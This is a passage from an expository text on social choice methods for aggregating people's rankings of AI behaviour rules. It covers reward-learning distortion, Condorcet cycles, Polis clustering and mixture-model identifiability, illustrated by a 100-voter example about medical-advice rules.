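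The method satisfies Pareto and follows the majority on every pair whenever a producible ranking does so. It ranks an option first if more than half the voters do, and moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose. A computer can find the ranking quickly. But Ge and colleagues present the method as a theoretical result and don't claim that it trains better models. It also needs reliable information about which preferences are unanimous. It would not help with the 100 voters, because the options' Copeland scores are all equal and the voters agree unanimously on nothing, so the result would depend on how the organiser broke the tie.

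### How much satisfaction a method can lose

Distortion measures how much harm a method can do, which the conditions it violates don't show. Suppose each option gives each person some utility between 0 and 1, but the method's only input is people's comparisons between options. Its distortion is the highest possible ratio of the average utility of the best available choice to the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had. Like any sum of utilities, this measure assumes that utilities can be compared between people.

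Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out the distortion of the main training methods. They assume that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

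D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The reason is that very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of the people get utility 1 from one response and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from that response and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then comes out very close to 50–50, because the small group almost always chooses its favoured response and the large group leans only slightly towards the others. The small group's favourite has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the data identifies it. If there are many responses, a method can do no better than choose at random, and the average utility it achieves is about 2.5 times lower than the best possible.

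Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It does not use the scores, and trains a model towards responses that no rival model's would beat on average. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and no limit on how far training can move the model, the result is the maximal lottery.

Let ℓ be (p − ½)/β, where p is the chance of choosing correctly between utilities of 1 and 0. For any two options with utilities u and v, the chance of preferring the first is at most ½ + β(u/4 − ℓv). The lottery at least ties with the best choice on average, so its average utility divided by 4 must be at least ℓ times the best choice's average utility. The best choice's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D.

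The proof for the Borda count compares its winner with the best option only through third options, so it applies the same inequality twice and gives an upper limit of D² on distortion. Gölz and colleagues also show that the Borda count's distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

| β | Chance of choosing correctly between utilities 1 and 0 | Nash learning | Borda count, at most |
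|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable voters lead to worse guarantees. When people choose somewhat randomly, they choose almost at random between options they value about equally and more predictably when they care, so the percentages contain information about how much they care. Perfectly reliable voters give the same answer whether they care a little or a lot, and for them the Borda count and every method that always elects a Condorcet winner have unlimited distortion.

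The gap between the methods widens because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons pair a popular response, which the limit almost rules out, with one of two others, x or y. The majority mildly likes x, and a tiny minority loves y. The minority's votes make y win slightly more often than x against the popular response, so y gets the higher score and the model learns to give y, though x would give far more satisfaction. In cases like this, the distortion of standard reward learning grows exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any such limit.

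These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and used other ratings to measure satisfaction. The distortion of Nash learning averaged 1.28 even for the group it served worst. Coffee is a gentler test than medical risk, though, because choosing a coffee doesn't put anyone at risk of injury.

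The two sets of ratings for the 100 voters, from the discussion of ballots, give a rough idea of the stakes. R had 625 points, A had 425, and W had either 710 or 390, depending on how group 1 felt about warnings. W has the best total in the first case, but in the second the best total is 1.60 times W's. Across the two cases, the best total is at most 1.14 times R's and at most 1.22 times the maximal lottery's. Other ratings that fit the same ballots could reverse this comparison.

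### Choosing a method

The organiser can choose a method by deciding which conditions it should meet. If she thinks a Condorcet winner should always come first, she can use Copeland or Kemeny but not the Borda count. Suppose 51 voters rank the rules R, W, A and 49 rank them W, A, R. R is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, yet W wins the Borda count by 149 to 102. This is a reason to reject the Borda count if she thinks R should win, but someone else may favour the Borda count because nobody ranks W last and 49 people rank R last.

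The main advantage of this approach is that people can debate the conditions before anyone knows the result. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that voters often prefer whichever method helps their own candidate, so agreement is harder to reach once the votes are in. But several methods may meet the chosen conditions, and then the organiser needs another reason to choose between them.

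Statisticians often choose a ranking method by assuming that there is a true ranking, which voters perceive imperfectly. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of ordering any pair correctly, the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be true. If that chance is 60 per cent, the 100 ballots would be about 58 times as likely under a true ranking of R, W, A as under W, A, R. The assumption makes sense for judges estimating which bridge design is strongest. Berker and colleagues doubt that it suits AI alignment, where people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Group 3, for example, is hardly mistaken in finding warnings condescending.

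Berker and colleagues propose choosing the method whose result depends least on which voters happened to take part. The organiser lists acceptable methods, splits the voters at random into two halves and applies each method to both halves. For each method, she counts the pairs of options that the two results order differently, with half a point for a tie. She repeats this for many random splits and chooses the method with the lowest average. The list should contain only methods that treat all voters and all options alike. Otherwise, a method that always returned the same ranking could win by being perfectly consistent.

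In the medical example, the Borda count does poorly on this test. W leads R by only five points, so two random halves of the ballots rank them in opposite orders in about two-thirds of splits. Under instant runoff, this happens in fewer than one split in ten, because W can finish above R in a half only if R has the fewest first choices there.

Berker and colleagues tested the idea on 25 American local elections that used instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one method gave identical rankings in every split they tried, but the method varied between elections, and in some, instant runoff was the least consistent. They also examined rankings of proposals for a large radio telescope. The telescope's staff had considered dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before a Borda count as an improvement, but this made the results less consistent.

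This approach requires no true ranking, and the organiser can announce the procedure and the list of methods in advance. Its weakness is that the ballots help decide how they are counted. If some voters rank an option higher, the procedure may switch methods and place that option lower. Berker and colleagues prove that every procedure for picking methods has this defect if it treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when all ballots are reversed, although they found that it rarely occurred in practice. Consistency between halves also gives no information about people the organiser never recruited, or about whether a result is fair to the minority.

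Finally, the organiser can report the results of several methods, which is the most honest course when they disagree and takes little extra work. A table of the head-to-head votes is enough to compute the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny results and the maximal lottery, while plurality and instant runoff need the full ballots. But agreement between methods can mislead. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Kemeny all put A last, and an organiser might present this as a secure finding, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer A to R.

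A report with several winners also lets the developer pick the one it likes. To prevent this, the organiser should name one binding method before the vote and publish the results of the others as a check. If she had named the Borda count, the assistant would answer with a warning, and readers could see that it would have refused if a second choice had counted for less than a third of a first choice.

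## Checking whether the votes contain a cycle

The cycle among the 100 voters is one reason why six counting methods gave four different results. If one rule had beaten both others, Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery would all have chosen it. Arrow proved only that no method meets his conditions for every possible set of ballots, and a particular set may contain no cycle. Anyone who has the ballots can check whether they contain one. If they don't, majority voting on pairs gives an ordinary ranking.

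### Building the table and resampling the voters

For each pair of rules, the organiser counts how many voters prefer one to the other. She then counts how many of these contests each rule wins. If no contest is tied, the results form a ranking exactly when no two rules have the same number of wins. Four rules, for example, form a ranking when they have three, two, one and zero wins. R, W and A have one win each, so they form a cycle. In a longer list without ties, any cycle implies a cycle among three of the rules, so a program only has to check every set of three.

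To check for a cycle, the developer needs the majority result for every pair of rules. *Democracy Defended* (Mackie, 2003) describes a committee that votes between two options and then puts the winner against a third. The members think they have considered everything, but they never vote between the first loser and the third option, which would have revealed the cycle. If one rule beats all the others and the cycle is among the losers, the developer still knows which rule the majority prefers.

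A cycle can also be an accident of who took part. To test this, the organiser draws 100 ballots at random from her 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some ballots appear more than once and others not at all. She repeats this thousands of times and counts how many of the resamples contain a cycle. In the medical example, a resample contains the cycle whenever each group has fewer than half the ballots, which happens about 97 per cent of the time. If she had recruited only 20 people, split in nearly the same proportions (8, 7 and 5), the figure would be about 62 per cent, and she couldn't be confident that the wider public had a cycle.

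Resampling can also show that the winner is uncertain even when there is no cycle. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) analysed survey data on Germany's 2013 election, in which 799 people preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Christian Democrats beat every other party in the survey, but the Social Democrats did so in about a quarter of resamples. No resample contained a cycle. An organiser should therefore report how often each rule wins as well as how often a cycle appears.

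### Rules that fit on one line

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a cycle if their preferences are single-peaked along one line. With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle one last. The natural line for the medical example runs from R through W to A, from the most cautious rule to the least. Groups 1 and 2 fit it, but group 3 ranks W last. The other possible lines do worse:

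| Rule in the middle | Group that ranks it last | Voters who fit the line |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 75 |
| R | 2 | 65 |
| A | 1 | 60 |

If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the line, the median voter's favourite comes first. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered along the line by their favourites. Any option to the right of her favourite loses to it, because she and everyone to her left prefer her favourite, and together they are a majority. Options to the left lose by the same argument. Removing the winner from every ballot leaves the remaining preferences single-peaked, so the argument also gives a second place, and so on down the list.

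Without group 3, the cycle disappears. Among the other 75 voters, R beats both W and A by 40 to 35, and W beats A by 75 to 0, so the ranking is R, W, A. This identifies group 3 as the source of the cycle, but leaving the group out would be a bad way to remove the cycle, since it excludes a quarter of the voters. It also makes R the winner, whereas W would win if group 3's members disliked warnings less and all ranked the rules A, W, R. Everyone would then fit the line, and W would beat R by 60 to 40 and A by 75 to 25.

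If just 16 of the 25 voters ranked W above R instead, W would beat R by 51 to 49 and the cycle would be gone, even though the other nine still wouldn't fit the line. So single-peaked preferences are enough to prevent a cycle, but they aren't necessary.

This example also shows why checking for cycles doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose the organiser plans to publish the majority ranking if there is one and to use the Borda count otherwise. The original ballots contain a cycle, so she publishes W, R, A. After the 16 voters change their minds, she publishes W, A, R. The order of A and R flips although nobody changed their opinion of those two, so her plan violates independence.

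An even number of voters can cause a smaller problem. If 50 people rank the rules R, W, A and 50 rank them W, A, R, then R ties with both W and A, yet W beats A by 100 to 0. The ties aren't transitive, even though everyone's ranking fits the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. The organiser can announce this extra ballot in advance and use it to ensure that the number of ballots is always odd.

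When preferences are single-peaked, the organiser can also remove the reason to vote strategically by asking each person only for her favourite and choosing the median one. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median can change the result only by naming an option to the right of it, which moves the outcome further from her favourite. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply, because it concerns methods that must handle every profile.

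### Rules that differ in several respects

The line orders R, W and A only by how much they let the user do. Group 3 doesn't fit it because its members also care about how condescending the assistant sounds, and they consider the warning the most condescending of the three. Someone who weighs both can reasonably put the middle option last.

The rules in a longer list are likely to differ in more ways. A list might include one rule about medical risk, one about privacy and one about political neutrality, with no obvious order from left to right. Even if there is an order, a line of k options allows only 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings, which is 4 out of 6 for three options, 16 out of 120 for five and 512 out of about 3.6 million for ten. When options differ in two or more respects, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. According to Barbaro and Kurella,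 voters' favourites must be spread symmetrically around a central point, which is highly unlikely in a large election.

One can measure how close a group comes to fitting a line by taking the largest share of voters that any single line fits. For the 100 voters, this share is 0.75. That is low, because with three options and no ties the share can never be below two-thirds. At least one option must be ranked last by no more than a third of the voters, and a line with that option in the middle fits everyone else.

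List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used this measure on groups of citizens who ranked policies. Texans who ranked four or five goals for their electricity supply, such as low cost, a clean environment and new jobs, initially scored between 0.24 and 0.44. A list of AI behaviour rules may well be more like those goals than like three points on a single scale.

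### Whether discussion helps

List and colleagues used data from nine Deliberative Polls to test whether discussion brings people closer to a common line. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and afterwards answer the same questions again. Across thirteen issues, the share of people who fitted the best line rose by an average of 0.10.

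Most of the gain came on issues that people had thought little about. The largest gain was on how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should divide tax revenue, where the share rose from 0.52 to 0.80. On three prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, there was no average gain. Participants who knew more at the end gained more (0.15) than those who knew less (0.05), which suggests that learning contributed to the gain. Participants did not simply come to agree with each other, since agreement on the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues.

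This is fairly good evidence that discussion can give people a shared view of what they disagree about. In New Haven, half the participants discussed tax revenue before the other topic and half after it, and each half moved towards a common line mainly during its own discussion of tax revenue. But it is not evidence that discussion removes cycles, because all thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend, so there was no cycle at the top to remove.

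Discussion may help with behaviour rules, because few people have strong prior views on how an assistant should word a warning. For it to help with the 100 voters, 16 members of group 3 would have to come to prefer a warning to a refusal. Discussion might instead convince members of group 2 that warnings are condescending, which would make the preferences less single-peaked.

### How often cycles occur

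Cycles are very rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella analysed surveys of 424,413 people after 253 national elections in 59 countries, and turned respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but 74 per cent of resamples had no such cycle, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. When they counted cycles anywhere in the ranking, they found 5 among 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, or 0.06 per cent.

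Cycles were rare even where contests were close. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft by 376 to 368. A cycle would appear if both results flipped, or if both stayed the same and the GreenLeft, which narrowly lost to D66, beat it instead. Barbaro and Kurella explain that the double flip is very unlikely because most voters who would help to flip one result would not help to flip the other. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only order that would help to flip both.

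Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions, rather than a single line, to describe voters' ratings in 83 per cent of the elections. The important factor seems to be that parties in the middle of the political spectrum are seldom anyone's last choice. About 80 per cent of the Dutch respondents had single-peaked preferences over those three parties.

This is reassuring for an organiser whose voters don't fit a line perfectly, but in elections, parties and newspapers have spent decades telling voters who stands to the left of whom. Nobody has done this for AI behaviour rules, so voters may not agree on which rules lie in the middle.

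Data on AI outputs are closer to the subject. For Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, two panels of five professional designers compared graphic designs by four image-generating models. Each panel judged 80 prompts for each of several criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, nine in all. Zhu and colleagues counted the prompts on which the panel's majorities formed a cycle. If every designer ranked the four designs at random, this would happen on 21.1 per cent of prompts. They drew panels of the same size from other datasets for comparison:

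| What people ranked or rated | Panels with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Kinds of sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| AI-generated graphic designs (TASTE), by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |

These rates are far higher than in the election surveys, at least partly because one person can often reverse a majority on a panel of five.

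Zhu and colleagues argue that cycles should be more common than chance if the designers disagree because they belong to factions with incompatible tastes, and rarer if they roughly share one order and differ by random error. All nine rates were below the chance rate of 21.1 per cent, four of them significantly, although only the two typography results would remain clearly significant after correcting for nine tests. They conclude that there are no factions and that a developer should fit one shared set of scores.

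The test works for factions like those in the medical example. About 34 per cent of five-person panels drawn at random from a large public with the same proportions would have a cycle, compared with 7 per cent for random rankings of three options. But the test fails when there are only two factions. If each faction has one ranking, one of them has at least three members in any panel of five, so its ranking wins every contest and a cycle is impossible. A low rate therefore cannot rule out two factions. The designers' rankings did agree slightly on average, which counts against two evenly matched factions with opposite tastes, but not against factions whose tastes differ without being opposite.

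The head-to-head table for the whole public has a similar limitation. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, point out that every contest is a tie both when all six rankings of three options are equally common and when the public consists of two equal camps with opposite rankings. An organiser can tell these cases apart by also counting first choices. Each option gets a third of them if all rankings are equally common, but with two camps, two options get half each and the other gets none.

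No one appears to have published a count of cycles in rankings of AI behaviour rules, or in OpenAI's public data. *CoVal*'s crowd ranking cannot reveal a cycle, because Hitzig and colleagues averaged the positions people gave each response, and averages always produce an order. But the individual rankings are available. About 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt, so a researcher could build a table for each of the nearly 1,000 prompts and count the cycles. The researcher would need to recalculate the rate of cycles expected by chance, because the 21.1 per cent figure applies only to five raters without ties, and random rankings produce more cycles as the number of raters grows.

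### Riker and Mackie on what cycles mean

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argues against the idea of a popular will, partly because votes can contain cycles. Mackie (2009) sets out the argument in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*. When there is a cycle, whoever controls the order of votes can choose the winner. Voters can also misreport their preferences, and different methods can give different results from the same ballots. An observer who sees only the result therefore can't work out what the voters wanted. *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, a Cato Institute review of Riker's book, says he concluded that an election has no "true" winner. Riker still thought voting was useful for removing officials. Applied to AI, his argument would mean that a developer cannot learn from a public ranking which rules the public wants.

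Mackie replies that these problems are too rare, mild and easy to remedy to matter much. He says that cycles among large electorates are absent or trivial. Researchers had long estimated how often cycles occur by assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which he says makes cycles most probable. He says that cycles become less likely as the number of voters grows if there is even the slightest departure from that assumption.

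This last claim is too strong. It holds if the public leans towards a consistent order, but the 100 voters lean towards a cycle, and in their case the chance of finding a cycle rises from 62 per cent in a sample of 20 to 97 per cent in a sample of 100. However, the evidence since 2009 strongly supports Mackie on how often real electorates lean towards a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella also found that 93 per cent of Borda winners were Condorcet winners, so different methods usually agree on the winner.

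Ingham (2013) describes Mackie's reply as a challenge to Riker's factual premise. That challenge leaves open what to think of a vote that does contain a cycle. Mackie argues that cycles tend to involve similar options near the centre of opinion, so it matters little which one wins. This doesn't help with the medical example, where the cycle includes both a refusal and an answer without any warning. But the organiser there is better off than Riker suggests, because she can learn the voters' opinions from the full ballots even though no single ranking expresses them. She can see, for example, that 75 of the 100 voters prefer a warning to a plain answer, and she can publish the cycle along with the result of whichever method she named in advance.

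Mackie's evidence applies less well to rankings with many options and few voters per pair. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. If 1,000 people each compare 20 pairs, each pair gets only about 16 votes. With so few votes, a true majority of 60 to 40 would come out tied or reversed 28 per cent of the time. Even if the public had a consistent order for three rules, with a 60 to 40 majority on each pair, the votes would show a cycle by chance about 9 per cent of the time. If all 19,600 sets were like this, the table would contain about 1,700 false cycles, and any real ones would be hard to find among them.

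An organiser in this position has no grounds for saying either that the public is incoherent or that it has one clear ranking. She could run a second round in which everyone ranks all of the five or six leading rules. With 1,000 full rankings, the margin of error on each pair falls from about 25 percentage points to 3. A cycle that still appears when the votes are resampled is then probably real.

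## Finding clusters and testing whether they are real

Unlike the 100 voters in the example, real voters aren't already sorted into groups, so an analyst has to infer latent clusters from their answers. These clusters are different from groups that share a declared trait, such as age or country.

Analysts mainly use two methods to find clusters. One places voters on a map according to how they voted, then divides the map into groups. Polis, the open-source program Anthropic used to collect votes in 2023, works this way. The other is a mixture model, a statistical model that assumes each voter belongs to one of several hidden types, each with its own typical ranking. Either method will return several clusters if the analyst asks for several, so clusters in the output do not show that the public is really divided into groups.

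### How Polis sorts voters

In Polis, participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and they can add statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the program turns these votes into groups:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant did not vote on a statement, it enters the average of the votes that others cast on it. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes.
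2. It reduces each row to a point on a flat map by principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and discards the rest.
3. People who skipped many statements land near the centre, because averages fill most of their row. To correct for this, the program multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is how many of them that person voted on.
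4. It groups the points by k-means. This method places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until nothing changes. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, which reduces the data it has to send, and then combines them into two, three, four and five groups.
5. It keeps the number of groups with the best silhouette score. A person's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to members of the same group and b is the average distance to members of the nearest other group. The score for the whole map is the average over everyone, and 1 is perfect.
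6. A new number of groups has to come out best four times in a row before the program adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing while votes arrive.

Suppose the 100 voters use Polis and each agrees with their first two choices. Group 1 agrees with R and W, group 2 with W and A, and group 3 with A and R. The groups then occupy three points on the map, all equally far apart, and the score for three groups is exactly 1, so Polis correctly identifies the three groups.

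Polis may not find one group per ranking if people with the same ranking use the ballot differently. If half of group 1 agrees only with R, those 20 people move to a fourth point, and Polis would find four groups although there are only three rankings. The flat map can also distort the groups. Four groups that all differ equally need three dimensions, so a two-dimensional map shows some of them closer together than they are.

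Missing votes in the table are a further problem. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) found that in conversations with more statements than people could get through, the median participant voted on about 15 per cent of those available. For someone who voted on 15 per cent of all statements, step 3 multiplies their distance from the centre by about 2.6. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this increase may be too large early on, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

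### Why Polis so often reports two groups

Gelauff tracked down usable data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 of them in detail. He compared the number of groups that Polis had reported with the number he got by applying the program's own range of choices to the final votes:

| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
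| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The reported and recomputed numbers of groups matched in 70 of the 112 conversations for which Gelauff had both. Recomputing gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate. They differ because Polis recalculates while votes are coming in and starts each calculation from the last result, so the reported groups depend on how the conversation developed as well as on the final votes. The files that organisers can download contain only the final state, and Gelauff could not meaningfully recover the reported groups from them. Randomness inside the program doesn't explain the differences, since the groups stayed identical in 97.8 per cent of cases when he changed its random starting point.

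Three-quarters of the conversations ended with two groups, but this doesn't show that most public questions have two sides, because Polis chooses among two to five groups and can't return just one. The silhouette score can't identify a single group either, because it compares a person's own group with another group and is undefined when there is only one.

The score can favour two groups when there are none. Suppose people's opinions are spread evenly along a line. Cutting the line in half gives an average score of about 0.63, while three equal pieces give 0.59 and four give 0.57. Polis would therefore report two groups, even though people just either side of the cut would have almost the same opinions. A report of two groups is weak evidence that real groups exist, though the 85 conversations may still have had them.

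The Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, explains in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find but predictable and easy to interpret. The groups are partly meant to show participants where they stand, and a rough division can do that well. It becomes a problem when people treat the division as a finding about the public. According to Gelauff, facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely lead with the number of clusters. That number also affects which statements look like common ground, because Polis scores a statement by multiplying together its estimated support in each group. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

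### How a mixture model finds types

A mixture model must specify how each type of voter fills in a ballot. The Plackett–Luce model gives each option a positive strength. A voter picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the strengths, then a second choice in the same way from the options that remain, and so on. If the strengths are 0.6 for R, 0.3 for W and 0.1 for A, the ranking R, W, A has probability 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.45. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model from reward learning.

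The analyst chooses the number of types, k, and a program estimates each type's strengths and its share of the voters. It faces a circular problem, since it needs the types to sort the voters and the voters to estimate the types. The usual solution is to start with a guess and alternate between two steps:

- For each ballot, calculate how likely it is that each type produced it.
- Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities, and refit its strengths, counting each ballot in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.

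Suppose the program starts with two equally common types. Type 1 has the strengths just given, and type 2 has strengths of 0.1 for R, 0.5 for W and 0.4 for A. For the 100 voters, the first step gives:

| Ballot | Voters | Probability under type 1 | Probability under type 2 | Chance that the voter is type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, W, A | 40 | 0.450 | 0.056 | 89% |
| W, A, R | 35 | 0.043 | 0.400 | 10% |
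| A, R, W | 25 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 50% |

Type 1's share becomes about 51 per cent. The program then refits both types and repeats the steps until the estimates settle. Unlike k-means, this method can show that a voter's type is uncertain. In the table, it treats group 3 as half one type and half the other because the analyst allowed only two types, so those 25 people have no type of their own.

### Different publics, identical ballots

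Adding voters does not always make a mixture model's estimates more precise, because different sets of types can produce exactly the same ballots. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, adapt a theorem that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce types is unidentifiable if each ballot ranks m options and m is at most 2k − 1. Ballots that rank only three rules are therefore not enough to identify even two types.

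Their proof shows how to construct an example. Take two publics in which nobody distinguishes between W and A:

| Public | Share of voters | Strength of R | Strength of W | Strength of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both publics, R comes first on 52 per cent of ballots, second on 29.3 per cent and last on 18.7 per cent, and W and A share the other places equally. All six rankings are exactly as common in one public as in the other, so an organiser could not tell the two apart however many ballots were collected. Yet a fifth of the voters in the first public like refusal least, while both types of voter in the second like it best. The organiser therefore could not learn from these rankings whether a minority opposed refusal.

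The construction works because, when the other options have equal strengths, a ballot's probability depends only on R's position. There are only m positions, so the ballots cannot fully determine 2k types of this kind once 2k exceeds m.

This problem does not arise with the 100 voters because they all give one of three rankings, and no Plackett–Luce type could produce two of those rankings without producing others. Real ballots vary more, and the organiser needs at least four rules on each ballot to identify two types and at least six to identify three. Each ballot in OpenAI's 2025 study ranked four responses, so the rankings for one prompt could identify two types at most, although an analyst could learn more by linking each person's rankings across prompts.

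Li and colleagues used artificial data to test how much this matters. Each response was a list of k numbers, and each type ranked responses by a different number on the list. They then used a small language model to infer which type had produced each ranking. When rankings covered only two responses, the model did no better than guessing when there were three or four types, even with 100,000 rankings. Longer rankings made it more accurate.

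To fix this, they lengthen short rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them at the bottom. It is reasonable to assume that unpolished AI output is worse than the existing responses, and when they checked, over 81 per cent of the extra responses did score lower. This would be a poor way to study opinions on behaviour rules, because the extra positions come from an assumption and not from voters. An organiser who needs longer rankings should ask people to rank more rules.

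### One answer per person

Many AI datasets contain even less information than short rankings, because nobody can tell which answers came from the same person. If votes split evenly between refusal and a warning, half the voters may firmly want refusal and the other half a warning, or nobody may care and everyone may be picking at random. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish these two cases.

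A second answer from each person helps because it shows which opinions go together. If the organiser doesn't link each voter's answers, she learns only that 65 of the 100 voters prefer R to W and 75 prefer W to A. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 49 people would prefer both R to W and W to A, and about 9 would prefer both W to R and A to W. The actual counts in the linked answers are 40 and 0, which is a first sign of distinct types of voter.

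How much an analyst can learn from two answers per voter depends on what the analyst assumes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options. One comparison per voter is then enough to choose the option with the highest total utility, but not to learn how widely opinions are spread. Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of voters' weights, and so is one comparison if voters also grade how much better their preferred option is.

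Without such an assumption, nobody can use anonymous comparisons to learn even how the options rank by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for cases where there are at least two types of user and people choose somewhat randomly. If the data link pairs of answers by the same person, a developer can estimate how much the types differ and partly correct for it.

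In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) do not assume that people fall into types. They study how often each person must repeat the same comparison before a developer can rank options by average utility. The closer two options are, the more repeats are needed, but with the best methods the number grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the gap. If the gap shrinks to a tenth, these methods need a fixed number of extra repeats, while a simple method that estimates each person's utilities and averages them needs about a hundred times as many repeats as before. An organiser who wants only a ranking by average utility therefore doesn't need clusters but does need repeated answers, which are scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao report that an early dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had about 240,000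 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

### What a disagreement means

Repeating a question also shows whether a disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for a divided vote. People may have stable, opposite preferences, they may waver and answer differently on another day, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. Anonymous forced choices reveal the average direction of opinion, but not which explanation is right.

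To measure lasting disagreement, the organiser asks some voters the same question twice. She then calculates

2 × (chance that two people disagree − chance that one person's two answers disagree).

If 65 voters choose R and 35 choose W, two randomly chosen people disagree 45.5 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of people change their answer when asked again, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.455 − 0.05) = 0.81, close to the maximum of 0.91 for a 65 to 35 vote. If 45.5 per cent change their answer, lasting disagreement is zero, and there are no types to find on this question. Adding a "no preference" button shows how many people chose only because the form required an answer.

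The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A developer can average out wavering, might offer different behaviour to people with stable differences, and should probably ask a better question if most people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that fitted their assumptions, including that a person's two answers are independent once their type is fixed. Real people may remember and repeat their first answer, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The organiser can reduce this problem by waiting a few weeks before asking again.

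Polis data is better for finding and testing clusters than most comparison datasets because it keeps each person's votes together and lets people pass. However, Polis doesn't ask anyone the same question twice.

### Evidence for several rankings

Clusters can still be real, and sometimes a single ranking with random errors clearly can't explain the votes. Suppose each option has one score, and people compare the scores with some random error. If most people choose x over y and most choose y over z, then the majority for x over z must be at least as large as the larger of those two majorities. In the medical example, 65 voters prefer R to W and 75 prefer W to A, so at least 75 should prefer R to A, but only 40 do.

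Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to the choices of seven language models. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random errors could not explain the inconsistencies. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

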